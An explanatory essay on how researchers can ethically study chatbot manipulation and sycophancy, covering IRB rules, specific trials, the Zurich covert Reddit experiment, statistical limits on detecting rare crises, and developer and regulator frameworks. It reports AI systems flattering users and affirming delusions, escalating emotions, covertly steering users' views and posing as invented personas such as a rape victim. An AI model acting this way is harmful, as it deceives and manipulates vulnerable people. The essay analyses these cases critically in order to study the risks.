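In the United States, research ethics rules are based on the *Belmont Report* (1979), written by a national commission created by Congress. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide whether to take part and protecting those less able to decide. Beneficence means avoiding harm and maximizing benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, which includes not recruiting people because they are easy to manipulate.

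Federal regulations known as the Common Rule put these principles into practice. They appear in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) and cover research that the federal government conducts, funds or regulates. Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board (IRB), a committee of at least five people, has to approve it first. Several requirements in the two documents matter for chatbot experiments:

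- Informed consent. People must learn the purpose and foreseeable risks of a study before they agree to it, and can leave at any time without penalty.
- Risk and benefit. Researchers must keep risks as low as a sound design allows. The remaining risk must be reasonable given the benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- Vulnerable participants. Children, people with impaired decision-making and others who are easily pressured need additional safeguards.
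- Debriefing. Researchers may hide part of a study's purpose only if they have to, if the hidden risks are minimal, and if they have an adequate plan for explaining it afterwards where appropriate.
- Stopping. Where appropriate, researchers must monitor the data for safety, and the board can suspend a study after unexpected serious harm.

What a study may do depends heavily on whether it is "minimal risk", meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than in daily life or a routine medical or psychological examination. The Common Rule also exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from most of its requirements. These must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have lasting bad effects, and the participants must be adults who agree in advance. If the study deceives them about its purpose, they must have agreed to that possibility too. Only the intervention has to be brief,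 according to HHS's *Attachment B* (2017), so a ten-minute conversation can have a follow-up survey months later, but a month of daily conversations would be much harder to call brief.

Under the University of Portland's *Minimal Risk* guidance, a minimal-risk project must also not try to cause lasting, significant negative change in people's behaviour, including their attitudes to themselves and others. An experiment designed to produce a delusion or a family breakdown would therefore not qualify as minimal risk.

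CTSpedia's *What Makes Some Research "Minimal Risk?"* points out that the definition of minimal risk doesn't specify whose daily life is the standard. If the standard is each participant's own life, another flattering conversation might pose no extra risk to someone who already talks to a flattering chatbot for 14 hours a day. But that standard would let researchers expose people to more danger because they were already in danger, which conflicts with the principle of justice.

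The balance of risk and benefit would rule out a direct trial of whether sycophantic chatbots cause crises. Suppose such a chatbot raised the rate of crises from one user in 1,000 to two. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and the chatbot would cause roughly 23 crises. Researchers would also have to intervene when a participant stopped sleeping or mentioned suicide, so the trial would record the warning sign but not what would have happened without the intervention.

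### How three studies protected participants

An MIT committee classed the 2024 conspiracy study as minimal risk and exempt, Costello and colleagues report. The study's design made it easy to justify, but also unlike a crisis case. Participants had to agree to take part and confirm that they were at least 18, which excluded teenagers such as Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Their conversations lasted about eight minutes, which limited their exposure, and the AI argued for the accepted account of events rather than validating the conspiracy theory.

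Sabour and colleagues needed stronger safeguards for their 233 participants because some of their chatbots were meant to steer people towards harmful choices. They excluded people who reported a physical or mental illness or were being treated for one, which removed many of the people most likely to have a crisis. The scenarios were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to confide in the chatbot and nothing to lose by following its advice.

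An ethics committee at the University of Hong Kong approved the study. The researchers first told participants that it was about personalized AI help with decisions. Afterwards, they explained its real purpose and the best option in each scenario, and invited anyone who felt ill effects to contact them. This debriefing was necessary, but it meant that nobody could find out how long the bad advice would otherwise have influenced participants.

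Before Google DeepMind's five-day trial of relationship advice, Akbulut and colleagues changed the chatbot itself. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they rewrote its instructions and ran internal pilots to check that this had solved the problem. The published instructions for the personalized versions include rules against catastrophizing, projecting emotions onto the user or making the situation more emotional than the user does. The researchers say they updated every version, but the printed instructions for the unpersonalized one don't include this wording.

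The rewrite was sensible, but it suppressed a behaviour that may contribute to crises, in which the user and chatbot intensify each other's messages. The trial's finding that personalization did not bring people closer to the chatbot therefore applies to a model instructed to stay calm. The pilot suggests that a chatbot can escalate emotions without being told to manipulate, though the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

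Future safeguards could widen the gap between experiments and real-world cases. Wardle and colleagues note that much of the guidance on debriefing concerns single articles or posts, and may be inadequate after a conversation that adapts to the person. They suggest follow-up assessments, or excluding people whose beliefs seem especially likely to harden. Excluding those people would protect them, but researchers would then learn even less about them from experiments.

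Cost is also an obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour. At that rate, paying 1,000 people to each talk with a chatbot for 300 hours, as long as Allan Brooks spent with ChatGPT, would cost $6 million.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more realistic experiment by not telling the participants about it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI accounts to post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change or significantly challenge their view. The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about one for every 13 comments, according to The Decoder.

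Some accounts in the Reddit experiment claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A second AI searched people's posting histories for clues to their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this second AI's instructions, which falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

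The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment to members in April 2025 and filed a complaint with the university. They objected that the researchers had manipulated people instead of just observing them, and had not asked permission. According to Search Engine Journal, they also said the ethics commission had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. The moderators, who had helped other researchers in the past, contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's research on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts.

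Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the Reddit experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that members would no longer trust that they were debating people. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst argued more generally in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that participants provide a service and must know about even low risks.

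The university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. When the moderators complained, the university said the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The lead researcher received a formal warning.

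After Reddit announced it would make formal legal demands, the university said it would investigate, and the ethics committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. The researchers decided not to publish the results, although a preliminary write-up had already circulated. Wardle and colleagues take the university's quick response as a sign that it would not tolerate such research. That seems generous, since the university initially defended publication.

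The researchers reasonably argued that people behave differently when they know an AI is trying to persuade them. But that meets only the first of the Belmont conditions for hiding part of a study. Ethics boards can waive consent for some minimal-risk research, so a defender of the experiment would also have to argue that an invented account of rape poses no more than minimal risk, even to rape survivors. The researchers also left the moderators to tell the forum's members about the experiment.

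Even this experiment was far from crisis conditions. The AI posted individual comments in public, where other people could reply, and argued against views that posters had asked others to challenge. Breaking the rules on consent gave the researchers a natural setting and topics that people had chosen themselves, but the experiment still did not include weeks of private conversation in which an AI forms a close relationship with someone and affirms their beliefs.

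### What researchers can still do

Researchers can study a suspected harm by trying to reduce it instead of causing it. They could recruit people who already use chatbots heavily and have a high risk of mania or psychosis, then randomly give half of them a less sycophantic version. If ordinary chatbots cause crises, the group with the modified version should have fewer. If the crisis rates were 2% and 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

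Such a trial would provide some of the best possible evidence on whether sycophancy matters. But researchers would have to monitor both groups and intervene when someone became ill, which would prevent some crises and make any difference between the groups harder to detect. The trial would also need either a company's cooperation or a separate app that people liked enough to use. If a company took part, the contract should guarantee that the researchers can analyse and publish the data whatever the result.

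The 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, shows that researchers can study people with significant symptoms if clinicians supervise. Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

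Supervised trials can show how often dangerous moments arise and whether a chatbot handles them well, but not what would have happened without staff supervision. Therabot's benefits are also weak evidence about general-purpose chatbots, because its developers designed it as a treatment. In such trials, the research team usually holds the transcripts, and medical privacy limits how widely it can share them.

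Donated chat logs let researchers study harmful conversations that have already happened. The main improvement on existing collections would be a comparison group of equally heavy users who had no crisis. Researchers could ask them to donate their logs too, then check whether chatbots had affirmed both groups equally often. Any difference could still reflect what the users asked for, because nobody randomized the replies.

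Users can decide whether to donate their chat logs, and the research team then controls access to them. The Common Rule exempts some analysis of existing data if researchers record it without identifying people and don't contact them. It also defines a human subject as a living person, so the logs of someone who has died may fall outside it. Neither provision fully protects privacy. Wardle and colleagues warn that a detailed conversation can identify someone even without their name. Logs can also contain secrets about partners, relatives and colleagues who never agreed to the donation.

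A natural experiment uses a change that researchers did not make. When a company withdraws a model or introduces a feature, researchers can check whether psychiatric admissions or calls to crisis lines change soon after. They can study serious outcomes this way without exposing anyone to additional risk. However, ChatGPT's memory update and its short-lived sycophantic version both came out in April 2025, so a change in admissions would be hard to attribute to either one.

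A staggered release would be more informative because researchers could compare places with the feature to places still waiting for it. Hospitals and public agencies hold the health data, but the company holds the records of who used which version. Without a secure way to link these records, researchers would have to look for a small effect among users in figures for the whole population.

Companies can run the largest experiments themselves through A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. With a million users per group, a test would probably detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% in the share showing signs of psychosis or mania. It could measure how memory, warmth or sycophancy affects these signs in ordinary use, including among people who talk for hours. But signs in a chat are not diagnoses, and a version that encouraged people to confide more could appear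 to make them sicker.

A test also shows only what the company chooses to measure. After the April 2025 episode, OpenAI said its A/B tests had suggested that users liked the sycophantic version, but their liking it is not evidence that it was good for them.

The Common Rule generally doesn't cover a private company's product tests unless the government funds or regulates them, and users may know as little about a test as the Reddit posters did. The best defence of A/B tests is that if the company released an untested version to everyone, it would expose more people and learn less. This defence is reasonable when the company expects the change to be safe, but not when it already suspects that the change makes people delusional. The company also holds all the data, so outsiders may never learn that a test took place or what the results were.

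## Which evidence better predicts manipulation risk

Whether experiments or crisis records better predict manipulation risk depends on the type of harm. A campaign can win an election by slightly influencing millions of people, while a con artist needs a large effect on one person. A chatbot may contribute to a delusion without any intent to influence the user.

| Risk | What a good predictor must capture | Closest existing evidence |
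|---|---|---|
| Mass political persuasion | How many people the message reaches, how far it moves them and how long that lasts | Field experiments and campaign response rates |
| Commercial steering | What people buy when they ask a chatbot for advice | Experiments with a hidden aim and real choices |
| Deliberate targeting of one person | What a persistent attacker can achieve with someone over weeks | Little that is direct |
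| Unintended harm to a few users | How often heavy users have crises, compared with similar people who don't use chatbots | Company and clinical data, read alongside crisis records |

### Political persuasion needs an audience

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide political persuasion into two steps. A voter has to receive a message before deciding whether to accept it. Roughly,

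average effect on the population = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

Survey experiments measure how persuasive a chatbot conversation is, but not how likely people are to have one, because participants are paid to take part. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose experiments produced some of the largest effects on policy opinions, largely agree. They note that exposure to online content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure, and that 14 minutes of sustained discussion is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

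A campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections provides some evidence on the first factor. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the campaign used AI chatbots to canvass by text message, and only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 14 points, the average shift among all targeted voters would have been about 0.24 points.

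Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in those elections and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because most advertisements aren't conversations and the Republicans might have lost by more without them.

A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to find an audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a similar situation with 3,160 people. Some spent eight weeks using a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

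Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

This is the best evidence so far that the survey results don't carry over to everyday use. However, the overall effect reflects both how rarely the subject came up and how well the arguments worked when it did. If hidden arguments worked as well as open ones, they would have needed to reach only about a tenth of users to produce this result. People who discuss politics with a chatbot every day could be affected much more than the average user. A one-point shift that lasted until polling day could also decide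 a close election.

The first factor could also grow. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. They judged traditional methods much easier to scale, but expected the risk to increase as more people used chatbots.

People might become harder to persuade as they learn to recognize AI arguments, although there is little sign of this yet. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI argued against people's opinions on subjects such as the best time of day to exercise. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more than those who believed they were talking to a person. Many assumed that an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. By contrast, in the first of Chen and colleagues' 2025 experiments,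 whether the chatbot identified itself as an AI or a human made no measurable difference.

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may protect them better than telling them it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A simpler label had little effect. A chatbot that hides its intent therefore avoids some suspicion, but it has to wait for the subject to come up.

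### When people ask for advice

Someone who asks a chatbot which book to buy has already raised the subject and is paying attention to the answer. The sponsored-book experiment is therefore more realistic than one that pays people to debate politics. The small effect Kalla found offers little reassurance here, because a shopping assistant can recommend a product as soon as the user asks, without weeks passing before the subject comes up.

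The book experiment leaves out much of what determines whether commercial steering is profitable. Real customers can return a product or stop trusting an assistant that has given them bad advice. A good prediction would need data on purchases, returns and repeat purchases over several months, preferably from a randomized comparison of a neutral assistant with a promotional one. Retailers and AI companies could easily collect this data but have little commercial reason to publish it.

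Crisis records are a poor guide to this risk because a customer who pays £20 too much will probably never notice, let alone contact a journalist.

### Targeting one person

An attacker who can accept any victim is more likely to succeed than one who needs a particular victim. Suppose a chatbot could talk one person in 1,000 into handing over their savings. A criminal who tried it on 10,000 people would expect ten successes and could drop everyone who didn't respond. Someone trying to manipulate one official would have a 0.1% chance, unless the official was unusually vulnerable. The average effect in an experiment predicts neither result well, because experimenters can't concentrate on the participants who seem easiest to fool.

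Controlled experiments also have to follow ethical rules that an attacker would ignore. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, argues that these limits may make experiments understate what AI can do. In an internal OpenAI test, human raters put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from the Reddit forum r/changemyview. In the University of Zurich's covert experiment on the same forum, AI accounts invented personal histories and reached about the 98th percentile of real users. The comparison is suggestive at best and can't show that the lying made the difference, because the first figure measures raters' opinions of the arguments and the second measures success at changing minds.

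Linch nevertheless gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Linch's best guess is that current systems fall between a typical person and a typical professional persuader, if persuasion includes things like building relationships and holding attention. But it is hard to know how much successful manipulation goes unseen. Researchers can find the thousands of ignored posts left by a failed social media campaign, but they may miss a successful private deception because the victim hasn't realized what happened.

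How long someone spends with an AI may matter more than how persuasive the AI is. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people should be hard to talk into important actions in a short exchange with a party they don't trust, because evolution would have weeded out anyone that gullible. Friends and partners probably have far more influence because they spend so much time with a person. So an AI of ordinary persuasive ability could have a large effect on someone who talked to it for hours every day.

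On this view, a companion chatbot that someone has relied on for a year is a more likely threat than a chatbot that can persuade a stranger in ten minutes. The argument is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that people attached to a chatbot become much easier to steer towards a goal they would otherwise reject.

The attacker's choice of model also affects the risk. When Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories, one mostly argued against them. An attacker would use another model, or retrain one with downloadable weights. Results for the most persuasive model that will cooperate therefore predict this risk better than the average across models.

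#### Do the crisis cases prove that it is possible?

Some people treat the crisis cases as proof that chatbots can exert extreme influence. Their argument has force because one genuine example is enough to refute the claim that this never happens, even if average effects are small. Eugene Torres went from asking about simulation theory to reordering his life around it within days, and no experiment has produced anything similar.

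A crisis case is a genuine example only if the chatbot caused the change, and the records rarely settle this for any one person. Even if the cause were certain, the cases would show that a chatbot can help someone into a delusion, not that an attacker could choose the person and the belief in advance. Allan Brooks's theory, for example, grew out of his own question about pi. Nobody knows whether a chatbot set up to steer him could have led him to a conclusion he had no interest in.

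The cases are more useful for identifying possible risk factors to study, namely long conversations, lost sleep, affirmation and isolation. Researchers would not have found any of these through a survey experiment with a stranger.

### What average effects say about rare harm

Suppose that a chatbot moves one user in 10,000 from 0 to 100 on a scale of belief in a delusion and has no effect on anyone else. The average rises by

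100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 points

If a chatbot completely changed the view of reality of one user in 10,000, moving each of them 100 points on a 100-point scale, the average rating would shift by 0.01 points. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 28 points, a trial would need about 120 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that shift. Among 800 million weekly users, the same rate would mean 80,000 people affected.

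Researchers could look for the extreme individuals instead of the average, but they would first have to recruit one. The chance that a trial with 4,000 people using the chatbot includes no such user is

(1 − 1/10,000)^4,000 ≈ 67%

It would take about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study of expert persuaders involved 6,923 people, of whom at most about 5,600 talked to a persuasive AI. The others met only human persuaders or a control chatbot. If none of those who talked to a persuasive AI suffered a crisis, the same 3/*n* calculation as for Kirk and colleagues' trial would, at best, put the true rate of crises below roughly one in 1,900.

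Even this limit depends on several assumptions:

- Participants are as vulnerable as the users of interest.
- The researchers would find out about a crisis. A rating of agreement with a policy doesn't record one, especially if it begins a week later.
- The trial reproduces the exposure that causes the harm.

The last assumption matters most, and it is far from true here. The study's 18,978 conversations had a median length of about 14 minutes, so together they lasted roughly 4,400 hours. Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours, so the study contains about as much conversation as 15 people like him would produce. If the risk of a crisis depended only on hours of conversation, 4,400 hours without one would still be compatible with a crisis rate of up to 18% among people who talk for 300 hours.

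That calculation favors the study because it counts the conversations with humans and control chatbots. It also assumes that thousands of separate chats carry the same risk as one person's unbroken three weeks of chatting. If a crisis needs a long build-up, short chats can't rule out any crisis rate. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial doesn't solve the problem either, because its conversations total only about 5,000 hours.

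#### Is the randomized trial the wrong tool?

Wardle and colleagues also object that most trials treat persuasion as a change of attitude in response to a single stimulus, whereas it unfolds over time and depends on what people think the chatbot is. One person may see a reply as expert knowledge and another may see it as a company's script, so averaging their responses can hide opposite reactions. Participants in the same group don't all receive the same treatment either, because each user's messages change what the chatbot writes next.

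These are good reasons to read transcripts and interview users, but weaker reasons to doubt randomization, which Wardle and colleagues themselves consider essential. A trial can last for weeks, as Kalla's did, measure more than attitudes, and vary people's ideas about the chatbot, as Tomaino's studies did. Variation between conversations doesn't bias the average effect, although it makes the average less informative about any one user.

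For rare unintended harm, the trials are therefore limited more seriously by their size, the hours of exposure and the choice of participants. Company data can overcome all three limits, but they lack a fair comparison group. Until a staggered release or a company's own randomized test provides one, crisis records are better for identifying what might go wrong, and company data are better for setting bounds on how common the warning signs are.

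### What developers and regulators rely on

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release, listed persuasion among the main risks. In 2024, OpenAI used the framework to rate its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. Chen and colleagues criticize this rating because it relied mainly on people's judgements of how persuasive the model's messages seemed. Such judgements rarely match how much a message changes people's minds, so the rating could have been much too high or much too low.

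OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version covers only severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't fit the framework's criteria. The company now handles persuasion through rules for how its models should behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model.

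The evidence on reach gives this decision some support for political persuasion. The new mental health tests address problems closer to those in the crisis cases, but they grade the chatbot's replies and don't measure what happens to users, so a good score can't show that a month of conversation is safe.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Randomized experiments such as those of Akbulut and colleagues can help determine whether a model has reached this level, because they can test whether it is better at manipulating people than an older model. They are less suited to detecting rare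 cases in which a model harms a user without anyone misusing it.

The European Union's AI Act covers individual harm more directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect, and the provider needn't have intended the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. It is less clear whether the Act covers a chatbot that is simply too agreeable, since its developers may not have designed its flattery as a manipulative technique.

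The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess. The code defines it as strategically distorting beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. This definition fits an election campaign or an attempt to deceive a minister much better than it fits Brooks's case, because nobody was targeting him.

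The code also asks companies to report serious incidents linked to their models, including deaths and serious harm to mental health. Those reports could become a more complete record than lawsuits and newspaper investigations, because companies can find cases that lawyers and journalists haven't heard about. To estimate risk from the reports, regulators would also need to know how many people used the same model for as long without being harmed.
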